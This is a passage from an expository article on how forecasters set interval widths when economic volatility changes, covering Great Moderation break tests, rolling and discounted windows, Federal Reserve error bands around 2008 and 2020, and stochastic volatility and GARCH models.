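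McConnell and Perez Quiros let the variance switch in either direction. Their model had separate hidden states for the mean and the variance, with an estimated residual standard deviation of about 0.93 points in the volatile state and 0.37 in the calm one. The probability of the calm state rose sharply in 1983–1984 and stayed high. With a constant variance, the model barely detected the recession of 1990–91, because a mild slump was hard to distinguish from the normal variation of earlier decades.

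They estimated a 99% chance of remaining in either variance state from one quarter to the next, which implies that a regime lasts 25 years on average. The data contain only one switch, so that figure is little more than a guess. The sharp rise in probability also depends on hindsight, because they used data up to 1999 to infer the variance state in 1984.

Bayesian date estimates for the Great Moderation are fairly precise. Stock and Watson describe a study by Marcelle Chauvet and Simon Potter of nine measures of economic activity, in which nearly all the probability for the break date fell on 1983 or 1984. A longer record does not make the date much more precise, because observations far from a break add little information about its exact quarter. Stock and Watson's estimates from several components of GDP had margins of error similar to those from GDP alone, although combining series that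 changed together should in theory make the date more precise.

### Delay near the end of the record

Tests that compare averages on both sides of a date need enough observations on each side. Economists therefore exclude, or trim, a fraction ε of the record at each end, often 15%. If a break occurs after m quarters, the search can include its date only once the number of later quarters reaches

ε × m / (1 − ε)

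For a record that began in 1953, with 124 quarters before the 1984 break, the wait is 22 quarters, so the test could not have dated the break before 1989. For a record that began in 1875, the wait would have been about 19 years. A forecaster who wants to detect recent changes should therefore also run the test on a shorter record.

The Inclán–Tiao test needs no trimming, but D_k must return to zero at the end of the record, so a recent change has little effect on it. The table shows the delays for all three tests, calculated from expected values with normal errors.

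| Quarters before the break | Change in volatility | Inclán–Tiao | κ₁ | Likelihood ratio, 15% trimmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | halves | 24 | 32 | 16 |
| 40 | doubles | 8 | 19 | 9 |
| 124 | halves | 35 | 40 | 22 |
| 124 | doubles | 10 | 15 | 22 |

Trimming determines both likelihood-ratio figures for the longer record. If volatility doubled after 124 quarters, the statistic at the true break date would exceed 8.6 within 7 quarters, but trimming would exclude that date from the test for another 15.

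With a delay of 35 to 40 quarters, the tests would detect the Great Moderation between late 1992 and early 1994. Maximo Camacho and Gabriel Perez Quiros checked this by repeating the tests on actual data as the record grew, and found the first clear signal around 1991–1992, according to Gadea-Rivas, Gómez-Loscos and Pérez-Quirós (2014), in *The Two Greatest. Great Recession vs. Great Moderation*. McConnell and Perez Quiros issued the first version of their paper in 1997. These tests therefore could not have avoided about half of the fifteen or so years between the break and the first journal articles, while for the rest of that time the evidence was available but nobody had published it.

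Gadea-Rivas and colleagues also studied how long a return to high volatility would go unnoticed. They extended the US growth data beyond 2013 with simulated quarters that resembled growth before 1984. With five years of simulated data, the Bai–Perron method found a new break near the Great Recession in 30% of simulations and κ₂ found one in 15%. With ten years, the shares were 58% and 41%.

The Bai–Perron test found no break, not even the one in 1984, in 17% of the ten-year simulations, and the κ₂ test found none in 35%. A fall in volatility and a later rise partly offset each other in a test that begins by looking for a single break. A forecaster who relied on a finding of no break would conclude that volatility had been constant and would set intervals from the pooled variance of all three eras.

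### Monitoring for a new break

A forecaster who repeats a retrospective 5% test every quarter to watch for a new break will almost certainly get a false alarm eventually. *Monitoring Constancy of Variance in Conditionally Heteroskedastic Time Series* (Horváth, Kokoszka and Zhang, 2006) develops sequential tests that control the overall probability of a false alarm. The tests assume that the variance was stable during the first m observations and check each new observation as it arrives.

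A simple version estimates the variance s² from the first m quarters, along with w, the standard deviation of the squared errors. After k new quarters, it signals a break if

|sum of (e² − s²) over the new quarters| > c × w × √m × (1 + k/m)

The limit widens over time because chance deviations accumulate and any error in s² affects every new term. Setting c to 2.24 keeps the probability of a false alarm at about 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. With a lower c, the test detects a break earlier but gives more false alarms.

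The following table applies this test to the earlier example, in which a change follows 40 stable quarters, just as monitoring begins. It again uses expected values and assumes normal errors.

| Chance of ever giving a false alarm | Quarters to detect a halving | Quarters to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 206 | 11 |
| 5% | 81 | 9 |
| 10% | 57 | 7 |
| 25% | 34 | 6 |

This test detects a doubling of volatility within three years at any of these levels, but it is nearly useless for detecting a halving unless the forecaster accepts a high risk of false alarms. At the 5% level, it takes 20 years to detect a halving that the retrospective test would detect in six. Part of the difference arises because this test controls the risk of false alarms over an unlimited future. A forecaster who plans to monitor for only ten years could use a lower limit.

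A change that comes long after monitoring began takes longer to detect, because the sum includes many quarters from before the change. A moving window avoids this by using only the most recent quarters. The methods in *Monitoring macroeconomic volatility* keep the probability of a false alarm fixed even if monitoring never ends. *Sequential monitoring for changes in GARCH(1,1) models without assuming stationarity* (Horváth, Trapani and Wang, 2025) allows the variance to respond to recent surprises without requiring the series to be stationary.

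The right false-alarm rate depends on what the forecaster does after an alarm. If the forecaster only looks more closely at recent errors, a 25% chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period may be acceptable. A false alarm does much more harm if the forecaster discards all earlier data, because the intervals then depend on a noisy estimate from a few quarters.

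## Choosing how much of the past to use

A test may take years to confirm that volatility has changed, but a forecaster who suspects a change still has to issue an interval next quarter. The forecaster therefore has to decide how much weight to give each past forecast error when estimating σ, the standard deviation of the next error.

### The options and their weights

The usual methods all average past squared errors and differ only in the weights. Expanding and rolling windows give equal weight to every error they contain, and so does an estimate based only on data since the last break. Discounting instead shrinks the weight of each error gradually as it gets older. Each quarter the forecaster calculates

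new s² = λ × old s² + (1 − λ) × e²

where e is the latest error and λ is a number slightly below 1. With λ at 0.95, an error loses half its weight in about 13 quarters, and the estimate is about as precise as one from a 39-quarter window.

Discounting adapts faster at first than a rolling window of similar precision, but more slowly later. Two years after a break, discounting at this rate gives 34% of the weight to errors from the new regime, while a 40-quarter window gives them 20%. After ten years, the window contains no errors from before the break, but discounting still gives them 13% of the weight.

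A forecaster can also combine several windows. Averaging the variances from windows of 20, 40 and 80 quarters discounts the past in steps, with 58% of the weight on the latest 20 quarters, 25% on the 20 before them and 17% on the earliest 40. If the density forecasts share the same mean, averaging them instead gives the same variance but fatter tails, which makes some allowance for not knowing which window is right.

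### Sampling noise against outdated errors

With n independent, normally distributed errors, the estimate of σ has a standard error of about 1/√(2n) of its value, or 16% for 20 observations and 8% for 80. Nine times out of ten, an estimate from 20 quarters will lie between 0.74 and 1.25 times the true value, so a nominal 90% interval will have a coverage of between 77% and 96%. With 80 quarters, the corresponding range of coverage is 85% to 94%.

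Noise also lowers coverage on average, to about 88.4% with 20 quarters, because an interval that is too narrow loses more coverage than one that is too wide by the same amount gains. The forecaster can correct average coverage for noise by using a multiplier of 1.725, from Student's t distribution for 20 observations, instead of 1.645, but this does not correct for outdated errors.

The interval score measures the effects of noise and outdated errors on the same scale. The table shows how much worse the expected score of a 90% interval is than if the forecaster knew σ. It assumes normal errors and 80 quarters of data before the break.

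| Data used | No break | Volatility halved 2 years ago | 5 years ago | 10 years ago | Volatility doubled 2 years ago | 5 years ago | 10 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | under 1% | 54% | 47% | 39% | 39% | 27% | 16% |
| Last 80 quarters | 1% | 53% | 44% | 27% | 38% | 23% | 9% |
| Last 20 quarters | 3.5% | 33% | 3.5% | 3.5% | 18% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Discounted, λ = 0.95 | 2% | 38% | 18% | 4% | 20% | 7% | 3% |
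| Only since the break | – | 9% | 3.5% | 2% | 9% | 3.5% | 2% |

Cutting the window from 80 quarters to 20 adds noise, but this raises the forecast loss by less than 3% in a stable economy. Keeping the longer window raises the loss by 44% five years after volatility halves. If volatility halved once every forty years, the average increase would be about 7% for the 20-quarter window and 14% for the 80-quarter one. The method in the last row of the table performs best, but it requires the forecaster to know the date of the break to within two years, and the tests can rarely date it that precisely.

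Fat tails weaken the case for short windows. If the errors have a kurtosis of 6.9, as growth did between 1984 and 2014, the standard error of σ with 20 observations is about 27%, compared with 16% for normal errors, and the loss from noise is roughly three times as large. A window of 40 quarters, or discounting with λ around 0.95, is probably a safer default for growth than the table alone would suggest.

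### When data from before a break still help

Pesaran and Timmermann's argument for keeping some pre-break data concerns regressions whose coefficients change. Old data bias the estimated coefficients towards their former values but also make the estimates less noisy. If the break is small or very recent, the reduction in noise can outweigh the bias, and the best window then starts before the break.

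The same reasoning applies to the width of an interval. Suppose that volatility fell 12 quarters ago, from 1.1 points to 1. An estimate of current volatility from those 12 quarters alone has a typical error of about 20%. Adding the 40 quarters before the break biases the estimate upwards by about 8% but reduces the noise to about 11%, so the typical error falls to 13%. If volatility had been 2 points before the break, adding the same 40 quarters would make the estimate more than 80% too high.

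As a rough rule, old errors are worth keeping while the change in volatility is smaller than the standard error of a volatility estimate based on new data alone. Romer estimates that prewar output was about 25% more volatile than postwar output, so a forecaster could reasonably have relied on prewar data for about two years after the break. After a fall as large as the one in 1984, a forecaster could reasonably discard the old errors almost at once, if they could recognise the fall.

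A forecaster can estimate the centre of the interval from a long history, giving less weight to the volatile years, and its width from a short one. Gadea and colleagues found breaks in the variance of American growth but none in its mean. If the mean really is constant, their standard deviations imply that five years after the 1984 break, the quarters from 1946 to 1984 still held about two-thirds of the information about average growth. Using those quarters to estimate σ would have made the intervals far too wide.

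Pesaran and Timmermann also pointed out that nobody knows the exact date or size of a break, which makes the best window hard to calculate. They proposed cross-validation, in which the forecaster tries several windows on recent data and picks the one that would have forecast best. For intervals, the natural test is the average interval score. But just after a break the forecaster has few relevant outcomes to judge by, and one extreme quarter can determine which window scores best. Pesaran and Timmermann also proposed pooling forecasts from different windows, which avoids relying on a single choice.

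In *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (2015), Luc Bauwens, Gary Koop and two colleagues used 60 macroeconomic series to compare methods for forecasting when there are structural breaks. No method was always best. Formal models of the break process did well in many cases, and simple rolling windows in many others. That supports combining methods, or at least checking that a forecast doesn't depend heavily on one of them.

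### The Federal Reserve's twenty years

*Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors* describes how the Federal Reserve chose its window. Reifschneider and Tulip weighed the noise in estimates from a short sample against the outdated errors included in a long one. They noted that a longer sample also makes the estimates less sensitive to whether a rare event falls inside it. The Federal Reserve chose 20 years and moves the window forward as each new calendar year of data becomes available. It also wanted a benchmark simple enough for policymakers to compare with their own judgement.

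The errors come from six sources: the policymakers, the Federal Reserve Board's staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the White House and two private surveys. For each source, the Federal Reserve calculates a root mean squared error for each forecast horizon and time of year, then averages across sources. The time of year matters because forecasts improve as the year goes on. For 1996–2015, the average error for current-year growth was 1.62 percentage points in first-quarter forecasts and 0.88 in fourth-quarter forecasts.

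Using six forecasters instead of one adds little information. Reifschneider and Tulip found that the forecasters' errors typically had correlations of 0.85 to 0.98, because they all missed the same surprises. Each estimate therefore rests on little more than 20 yearly outcomes. If the correlation is 0.9, averaging six forecasters reduces the standard error of the estimated σ only from about 16% to 14.5%. The twenty-year window is as noisy as the short window in the table and adapts as slowly as the long one.

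In the 1996–2015 sample, the Federal Reserve's 70% bands would have contained between 63% and 78% of growth errors, depending on the horizon. Reifschneider and Tulip could not reject the 68% expected under a normal distribution at any horizon, but they warned that the test probably had little power. They calculated the width of the bands from the same errors, so the result gives some evidence about the shape of the distribution but very little about whether the bands would suit later years.

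The forecasts for 1996–2015 were also too optimistic on average. For second-quarter forecasts of growth two years ahead, the mean error was −0.90 percentage points and the root mean squared error was 2.19. Removing the bias would leave a standard deviation of about 2.0. Reifschneider and Tulip attributed much of the bias to rare events, especially the financial crisis, and kept the bands centred on the forecasts. That seems reasonable with so few outcomes, although it leaves the bands slightly wider than the spread of the errors alone would require.

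### After 1984, the intervals were too wide

Gamber, Smith and Weiss (2009), in *Forecast Errors Before and After the Great Moderation*, examined whether forecasters' errors shrank along with the volatility of growth. Sean Campbell had examined the same question in 2007 using the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll that began in 1968, while Peter Tulip studied the Federal Reserve staff's forecasts. According to Reifschneider and Tulip, Campbell and Tulip both found that errors became much smaller in the mid-1980s.

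However, forecast errors shrank by less than the volatility of growth did. Professional forecasts explained roughly 30% of the variance of output growth before the Great Moderation and almost none afterwards. If the volatility of growth halved, the standard deviation of the errors fell by only about 40%. A forecaster's 90% interval, cut to half its width, would then have covered about 83% of outcomes.

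The Federal Reserve did not publish its error bands until 2007, but a rough calculation shows how its rule would have performed earlier. If errors shrank by 40% at the start of 1984, a band meant to contain 68% of outcomes would have contained about 87% in 1990, because fourteen of the twenty years in its window, 1970 to 1989, came from the volatile era. By 2000 that share would have fallen to 76%, and the window would have included volatile years until 2004.

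Intervals estimated from longer spans of past data did worse, as Clark's expanding-window intervals for 1985 to 2008 showed. For most of those years, a forecaster who stopped using data from the 1970s early would have had better intervals.

### In 2008, the intervals were too narrow

The twenty-year window therefore came to suit the Great Moderation about four years before the financial crisis. *The Failure to Forecast the Great Recession* (Potter, 2011) reviews the accuracy of forecasts by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's research staff. In October 2007 the staff forecast growth of 2.6% for 2008. Forecast errors from 1986 to 2006 implied a 70% chance that growth would be within 1.3 percentage points of that forecast, between 1.3% and 3.9%. When Potter wrote, the official estimate of growth in 2008 was −3.3%.

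The miss of 5.9 points was about 4.5 times the root mean squared error. Under a normal distribution, growth that far below the forecast has a probability of roughly one in 350,000. Forecasters should not have believed that figure, because about twenty calm years without such a slump are too little data to estimate its probability.

Some of the miss came from revisions to the data. According to the discussion beneath Potter's article, the first estimates put growth in 2008 only mildly below zero. Statisticians hardly revise the unemployment rate, so it is a cleaner test, and the failure there was even larger. Based on past errors, an April 2008 forecast of the unemployment rate at the end of 2009 should have been within 0.7 percentage points of the outcome 70% of the time. The actual error was 4.4 points, or more than 6 million additional people out of work.

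Judgement did not make up for this in time. The New York Fed staff thought throughout that the risks were mainly on the downside, but until November 2008 they put the chance of a recession as deep as the actual one at no more than 15%. Potter thought the biggest failure was complacency after two decades in which stability had seemed easy to maintain.

Ng and Tambalotti (2012), in *The Great Moderation, Forecast Uncertainty, and the Great Recession*, measured how much the choice of sample affected forecasts of growth, inflation and the federal funds rate for 2008–2009. They used two versions of a standard model of the kind central banks run. Both versions estimated the economy's dynamics from data for late 1984 to 2007. The first also estimated the size of the shocks from those years, while the second used data going back to 1954 for the shocks. The second version follows the same idea as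 using separate windows for the centre and the width of a forecast interval.

MacroBusiness' *The Great Modulation* (2012), an Australian commentary that reprinted part of the article, noted that the median forecasts were similar but the longer history gave a wider range. The recession was practically impossible in the model when only shocks from the Great Moderation were used, but adding shocks back to 1954 made it unlikely but well within the range of possible outcomes.

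Ng and Tambalotti made this comparison with hindsight, knowing that a severe recession had occurred. Every quarter from 1985 to 2007 would have been evidence against using the longer sample.

The interval score allows a rough comparison between using a long period and using only the calm years. On Gadea and colleagues' figures, estimating volatility from data for 1954 to 2007 would have made intervals about 60% wider than estimating it from the calm years. If the true standard deviation of errors in a calm year was 1.3 points, the wider 90% interval would have scored about 1.6 points worse in each calm year and about 23 points better in 2008. One year like 2008 would therefore have offset about fifteen calm years. The Great Moderation had lasted 23 years, so by this measure the narrow interval would still have been slightly ahead at the end of 2008.

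That result explains why a forecaster judged every year on accuracy would have had little reason to keep the 1970s in the sample. It doesn't show that the narrow interval suits a central bank or a bank regulator, because the harm from being unprepared probably grows faster than the score's penalty as the miss gets larger.

### How one crisis changes twenty years of ranges

The benchmark errors rose substantially after the crisis, especially for growth and unemployment, as Reifschneider and Tulip showed by comparing the samples for 1988–2007 and 1996–2015. Their chart doesn't list the earlier values, but Potter's figure allows a rough comparison. Potter gave an error of 1.3 points for an October forecast of the next year's growth. The 1996–2015 averages were about a third to a half higher, at 1.96 points for third-quarter forecasts and 1.75 for fourth-quarter ones.

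A single very large error could account for most of that, even if the errors in the other nineteen years were no larger than before. Nineteen errors with a root mean square of 1.3 points, plus one of 5.9, have a root mean square of 1.8. Reifschneider and Tulip acknowledged that their estimates implicitly assume a crisis like that of 2007–2009 once every twenty years, and would overstate uncertainty if such surprises were rarer.

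Between 1996 and 2015, growth from the fourth quarter of one year to the fourth quarter of the next had a standard deviation of 1.8 points, but forecasts two or three years ahead had root mean squared errors of 2.0 to 2.2 points. A forecaster who had known average growth for the period and predicted it every year would have done better. Using the volatility of growth instead of past forecast errors to set the long-horizon ranges would have made them too narrow.

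### The pandemic years in current ranges

The Federal Reserve has kept the pandemic in its sample. Its *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025) bases its ranges on summer forecasts for 2005 through 2024 and mentions no exclusions. The table compares these ranges with the equivalent figures from Reifschneider and Tulip, in percentage points.

| Root mean squared error, 1996–2015 → 2005–2024 | Current year | Next year | Two years ahead |
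|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 1.4 → 1.7 | 2.1 → 1.8 | 2.2 → 2.2 |
| Unemployment rate | 0.4 → 0.9 | 1.3 → 1.4 | 1.8 → 1.9 |
| Consumer price inflation | 0.8 → 1.0 | 1.0 → 1.7 | 1.0 → 1.4 |

The current-year errors for growth and unemployment rose most in proportion, which suggests that forecasts made in the summer of 2020 caused the increase. In June 2020, the median policymaker expected output to be 6.5% lower in the fourth quarter than a year earlier. It was 1.0% lower, an error of 5.5 points. If the other forecasters made similar errors, removing 2020 would cut the current-year range for growth from ±1.7 points to about ±1.2. The published range would then cover about 84% of outcomes in ordinary years, well above the intended 70%.

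The 2020 error was also favourable, because the economy recovered faster than forecasters expected. In a symmetric range, that error widens the downside as much as the upside. A forecaster who wants to keep 2020 in the sample but limit its influence could estimate the standard deviation by multiplying the average absolute error by √(π/2), which assumes normal errors. On the same assumptions, that would give a range of about ±1.5.

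With equal weights, extreme years leave the sample as abruptly as they enter it. The 2008 outcome will drop out of the Federal Reserve's window in 2029 and the 2020 outcome in 2041. The ranges will probably narrow at each date even if the economy has not changed. Discounting older years would have reduced the influence of both outcomes gradually.

The Federal Reserve relies on its policymakers' judgement to correct for such distortions. In June 2025, 15 of 19 rated uncertainty about growth higher than the average of the past twenty years, three rated it similar and one rated it lower. It also publishes an index of these answers, which is the number answering "higher" minus the number answering "lower", divided by the total. The index for growth was 0.76 in October 2007, so most policymakers had correctly judged before the recession that the historical range was too narrow.

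But between October 2007 and June 2025, the index for growth was zero in two rounds in 2016 and positive in every other round. If the benchmark were a fair average and the judgements accurate, uncertainty should have been below average a good part of the time. The answers may be useful for spotting a range that is too narrow, but collectively they have never indicated that one was too wide.

The Federal Reserve could change how it presents these ranges. *Fed chief Warsh skips rate-path 'dot,' launches communications review* (Saphir, 2026) reported that its new chairman, Kevin Warsh, had submitted no interest-rate projection in June 2026 and had begun a review of how the bank communicates. The bank still published its policymakers' economic projections in September (Federal Reserve, 2026).

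In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chairman, reviewed the Bank of England's forecasting and recommended that it drop its fan charts. According to the Bank's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), its forecasts used to represent its policy committee's "best collective judgement" but are now projections that a majority of the committee considers reasonable baselines. Staff also now give the committee more regular assessments of risks, uncertainty and alternative paths for policy. These can describe dangers absent from any window of past errors, but nobody can later check their coverage unless they include stated probabilities.

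## Modelling a variance that changes over time

With a rolling window or discounting, the forecaster has to decide in advance how quickly to forget old errors. The forecaster can instead model how the variance changes over time and use the data to help determine how fast the interval's width should change. The main models for this are stochastic volatility, GARCH and regime switching.

### Stochastic volatility

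In a stochastic volatility model, growth equals its predicted value plus a shock whose log variance follows a random walk:

growth in quarter t = m_t + √h_t × ε_t

log h_t = log h_(t−1) + ν_t

Here m_t is the growth the model predicts from earlier data, h_t is the variance of the error in quarter t, and ε_t is a standard normal shock. The second shock, ν_t, is normal with mean zero and variance φ. Modelling the log of the variance keeps the variance positive and makes it as likely to double as to halve. The variance does not tend to return to any fixed level.

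The value of φ determines how fast volatility can change. If φ is zero, the variance is constant. Clark's prior belief was that φ is around 0.035, which would mean that volatility typically moves by about 9% a quarter. After two years, volatility would have a 90% chance of being between 0.65 and 1.55 times its starting level.

Nobody observes h_t directly, and one squared error says little about it. With normal errors, a quarter of squared errors are less than a tenth of the true variance, and a tenth of them are more than 2.7 times as large. Economists therefore estimate the whole path of the variance at once, usually by Markov chain Monte Carlo, a method that draws each unknown at random given the current values of the others. For a single series, each round has three steps:

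1. Draw the coefficients that determine m_t, giving less weight to quarters with a high variance.
2. Draw a path for the variance that fits the resulting errors.
3. Draw φ, based on how much that path moves.

After many rounds, the draws represent the range of coefficients and variances consistent with the data. Clark discarded the first 10,000 rounds and kept every fifth round of the next 50,000.

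To obtain a forecast interval, the computer simulates the future once for each of the 10,000 remaining draws. It starts from the latest variance, adds a random ν to its log, draws a growth shock with the new variance, and repeats this for each quarter up to the forecast horizon. The 5th and 95th percentiles of simulated growth are the ends of the 90% interval. The simulated distribution has fat tails because it mixes high and low variances. With φ at 0.035, growth in a quarter two years ahead has a kurtosis of about 4, even though each shock is drawn from a normal distribution.

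The forecast depends most on the variance in the latest quarter, but the estimate for that quarter is the least reliable because there are no later data to inform it. Clark's estimate of volatility in 1990 was higher when he used data up to 1991 than when he used data up to 2008.

### GARCH and regime switching

In a GARCH model, past squared errors determine the variance:

h_t = a₀ + a₁ × e²_(t−1) + a₂ × h_(t−1)

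Once the forecaster has estimated the three parameters, the latest error and variance determine the next variance. Discounting is the special case in which a₀ is zero and a₁ and a₂ add up to 1. In a standard GARCH model, a₁ and a₂ add up to less than 1, so the variance tends to return to a long-run level of a₀/(1 − a₁ − a₂).

That tendency biases the variance estimate after a lasting break. Suppose a₁ is 0.1, a₂ is 0.8 and the old variance was 1, which makes a₀ 0.1. If the true variance falls to 0.25, the estimate settles at about 0.63, and the intervals remain 58% too wide until the forecaster re-estimates the parameters. If the true variance rises to 4, the estimate settles at 2.5. In both cases the estimate moves only halfway to the new variance, because a₀ still reflects the old one. Fang, Miller and Lee dealt with this by adding a break in variance to their GARCH model of growth.

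The table shows roughly how often a nominal 90% interval would contain the outcome after a sudden, lasting change in volatility, assuming normal errors and fixed parameters.

| Method | Volatility halved 2 years ago | 5 years ago | Volatility doubled 2 years ago | 5 years ago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling window of 80 quarters | 99.8% | 99.7% | 65% | 72% |
| GARCH, a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.8 | 99% | 99% | 78% | 81% |
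| Stochastic volatility, φ = 0.035 | 97% | 92% | 82% | 88% |

Stochastic volatility adapts fastest here because a φ of 0.035 implies a short memory. In a stable economy, its volatility estimate would be about as noisy as one from a 15-quarter window. A forecaster who fixed φ at a much lower value would get steadier intervals that took longer to adjust. Unlike the length of a window, φ can be estimated as part of the model. But a few decades of quarterly growth contain only limited information about φ, so the estimate also depends on the prior.

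In a regime-switching model, the variance jumps between a few levels, with a fixed probability of moving from one to another each quarter. Moramarco (2021), in *Optimal Regime-Switching Density Forecasts*, explains how to simulate it. The computer draws the economy's current regime, uses the transition probabilities to draw the next one, and draws growth from a normal distribution with that next regime's mean and variance. The resulting density forecast is a weighted average of the regimes' normal distributions.

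After a break, such a model's intervals change little at first and then quickly. With the two volatility levels from the earlier dating example, a model that starts with a 99% probability on the old level typically takes about 15 quarters to reach even odds between the two after a fall in volatility, and about six after a rise. Once most of the probability has moved to the new level, the model's estimate draws on all the existing information about that regime, so it is less noisy than one based only on the quarters since the break.

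The advantage disappears if the economy moves to a new level of volatility. An American forecaster who estimated the regimes from postwar data up to 1983 would have had no example of the sustained calm that followed. The model could only have used the nearest estimated level until enough new data had accumulated to change the estimates. A stochastic volatility model can reach any level, but only gradually.

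### Coverage on real data

Several studies have tested stochastic volatility on American growth. Clark added it to the models he used to make simulated real-time forecasts for 1985 to 2008. In *Modeling Time-Varying Uncertainty of Multiple-Horizon Forecast Errors* (2018), Clark, McCracken and Mertens took the published forecasts of the Survey of Professional Forecasters as given and modelled only their errors. They tested the results over the period from late 1983 to 2017.

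Diebold, Schorfheide and Shin (2016), in *Real-Time Forecast Evaluation of DSGE Models with Stochastic Volatility*, used a structural model, which derives the path of the economy from the decisions of households, firms and the central bank. They let the variances of shocks to technology, government spending and monetary policy change over time, and forecast growth from late 1991 to early 2011 using the data available at each date. Amir-Ahmadi, Mlikota and Stevanović (2025), in *Origins and Nature of Macroeconomic Instability in Vector Autoregressions*, forecast growth from 1980 to 2013 with a vector autoregression, which predicts several series from the past values of all of them. They let both the coefficients and the variances drift. They used revised data, so their test was not in real time.

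| Study | Nominal level | Shortest horizon: constant variance | Shortest horizon: stochastic volatility | A year ahead: constant variance | A year ahead: stochastic volatility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | 70% | 95% | 72% | 91% | 72% |
| Clark and colleagues | 68% | 78% | 72% | 80% | 76% |
| Diebold and colleagues | 70% | 89% | 76% | 91% | 76% |
| Amir-Ahmadi and colleagues | 68% | – | 68% | – | 79% |

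Clark's figures come from a simple autoregression. For the survey errors, "constant variance" means a rolling window of 60 quarters, which is harder to beat than the expanding windows in the rows for Clark and for Diebold and colleagues.

At the shortest horizon, all the stochastic volatility models have coverage rates close enough to the nominal level that the differences could be due to chance, since each study has roughly 80 to 135 outcomes and a standard error of four or five percentage points. In Clark's autoregression, the point forecasts of growth were about 2% less accurate with stochastic volatility than without it, so the better coverage came entirely from the intervals' width. If the errors were normal, the intervals were 87% too wide without stochastic volatility and about 3% too wide with it.

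Much of the gain from stochastic volatility came from adapting faster to the Great Moderation. In Clark's vector autoregression forecasts, the stochastic volatility intervals were usually much narrower than those from a 20-year rolling window until about the late 1990s. After that, the volatile years had mostly left the window and the two methods gave fairly similar intervals. A forecaster who starts using stochastic volatility long after a break in volatility should therefore expect less improvement than the table suggests.

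### Intervals for published forecasts

Central banks and budget offices mostly need intervals for forecasts that combine models with judgement, so the results for the Survey of Professional Forecasters are the most relevant to them. The main difficulty is that a survey provides errors for several horizons at once, and these overlap because they reflect some of the same surprises. Stochastic volatility models normally use one-quarter-ahead errors.

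Clark, McCracken and Mertens solved this by splitting each forecast's error into the later revisions and the error of the last forecast. Suppose forecasters predict growth of 2.0% for the fourth quarter in May, 1.6% in August and 1.9% in November, and the outcome is 1.2%. The May forecast's error of −0.8 points is the sum of the two revisions, −0.4 and +0.3, and the November forecast's error, −0.7. If forecasters use all the information they have, nobody can predict their next revision, so the pieces are uncorrelated and their variances add up to the variance of the whole error. They modelled the pieces with stochastic volatility and added the simulated values to get an interval for each horizon.

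For growth, stochastic volatility gave coverage of 68% to 76% across five horizons, compared with 78% to 80% for the rolling window. The rolling-window bands were roughly a quarter too wide if errors were normal. For unemployment, coverage was 61% to 71% with stochastic volatility and 73% to 87% with the rolling window. For consumer price inflation, the two methods did about equally well. Changing the window to 40 or 80 quarters didn't change the overall pattern, although coverage with the 40-quarter window was slightly closer to that of stochastic volatility.

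The method failed for the three-month Treasury bill rate. At the longest horizon, only 50% of outcomes fell inside the nominal 68% band, compared with 79% for the rolling window. A likely reason is that forecasters revised their forecasts in the same direction several times in a row, so adding the variances as if the revisions were independent understated the total variance. When Clark and colleagues used each revision to help predict the next, coverage at that horizon rose to 66%. But the same change raised the coverage of the growth intervals to between 73% and 77%, slightly further from the 68% target.

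They also compared the methods by the continuous ranked probability score, which penalises a density forecast for placing probability far from the outcome. Stochastic volatility improved this score by 3% to 9% for growth. They described the benefits as modest and acknowledged that a rolling window is simpler. An institution that must explain its intervals to the public might reasonably keep using a rolling window, especially when no break has occurred for a long time.

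### A known break and other models of variance

A single break in variance did about as well as stochastic volatility in the structural model. Diebold and colleagues estimated a version with one set of variances up to the end of 1984 and another afterwards. Its 70% intervals for growth covered 69% to 76% of outcomes, the same range as the intervals from random-walk stochastic volatility, and were about 14% narrower than those intervals. Both versions gave much narrower intervals than the constant-variance version, whose intervals covered about 90% of outcomes.

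However, the researchers chose the break date with hindsight. Their first forecasts date from January 1992, several years before the first journal articles identified the 1984 break. The model with stochastic volatility needed no break date to capture the fall in volatility. The single-break version also could not adjust when volatility rose in 2008.

The prior in the random-walk version was surprisingly restrictive. It gave a 90% probability that a shock's standard deviation in 2011 would be between 18% below and 22% above its 1964 level. The data must have outweighed the prior at least in part, since this version's growth intervals were about 30% narrower than the constant-variance ones. With a shorter record, a prior this tight could keep the intervals close to those of a constant-variance model.

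Clark and Ravazzolo (2012), in *The Macroeconomic Forecasting Performance of Autoregressive Models with Alternative Specifications*, compared stochastic volatility with GARCH and several other models. They used real-time data for the United States from 1985 to 2011 and for the United Kingdom from 1990 to 2010. Their main measure was the log score, the logarithm of the density that a forecast gave to the actual outcome (higher is better), and they didn't report coverage.

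In forecasts of American growth one quarter ahead, adding stochastic volatility to an autoregression raised the average log score by about 0.20, so the forecasts assigned roughly 22% more probability density to the actual outcomes. GARCH raised the score by 0.17. A model in which the coefficients and the variance change only at occasional random dates lowered it by 0.07. In a vector autoregression, the gains were 0.19 for stochastic volatility and 0.08 for GARCH. At longer horizons, stochastic volatility still did better than a constant variance, but GARCH did worse.

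No alternative consistently beat the standard random-walk version of stochastic volatility across variables and horizons. Fat-tailed shocks added little, and GARCH did best mainly for short-term interest rates. For growth, the evidence favouring stochastic volatility over GARCH therefore comes more from forecasts a year or two ahead than from forecasts of the next quarter.

Regime switching can also produce well-calibrated forecasts, but Moramarco needed a fairly elaborate version to get them. He combined 13 sets of assumptions about the number and nature of the regimes, and forecast four-quarter American growth one quarter ahead from 1978 to 2017. Some of the assumptions came from the Federal Reserve's stress tests, in which banks must show that they could survive a hypothetical recession. In one regime based on these tests, growth averaged about −6.3%.

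When Moramarco chose the weights that had given the most evenly spread PITs over the previous ten years, a test did not reject calibration, with p-values of 0.21 and 0.32 for two ways of combining the assumptions. The test rejected calibration for equal weights, the standard autoregression and the GARCH model estimated on an expanding window. Regime switching alone was therefore not enough to produce calibrated forecasts. The stress-test regimes also relied on hindsight, because the Federal Reserve published those scenarios between 2014 and 2018. Still, they show how a forecaster can include a regime that is missing from the estimation sample.

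### What happened in 2008

In the fourth quarter of 2008, the structural model with a constant variance assigned a higher predictive density to the fall in output than any of the versions with changing variances, because its variance estimate still reflected the volatile years before 1984. Clark and Ravazzolo found the same pattern in their vector autoregressions, where the models with stochastic volatility scored worse than those with a constant variance for a few quarters, then scored better again once their volatility estimates had risen.

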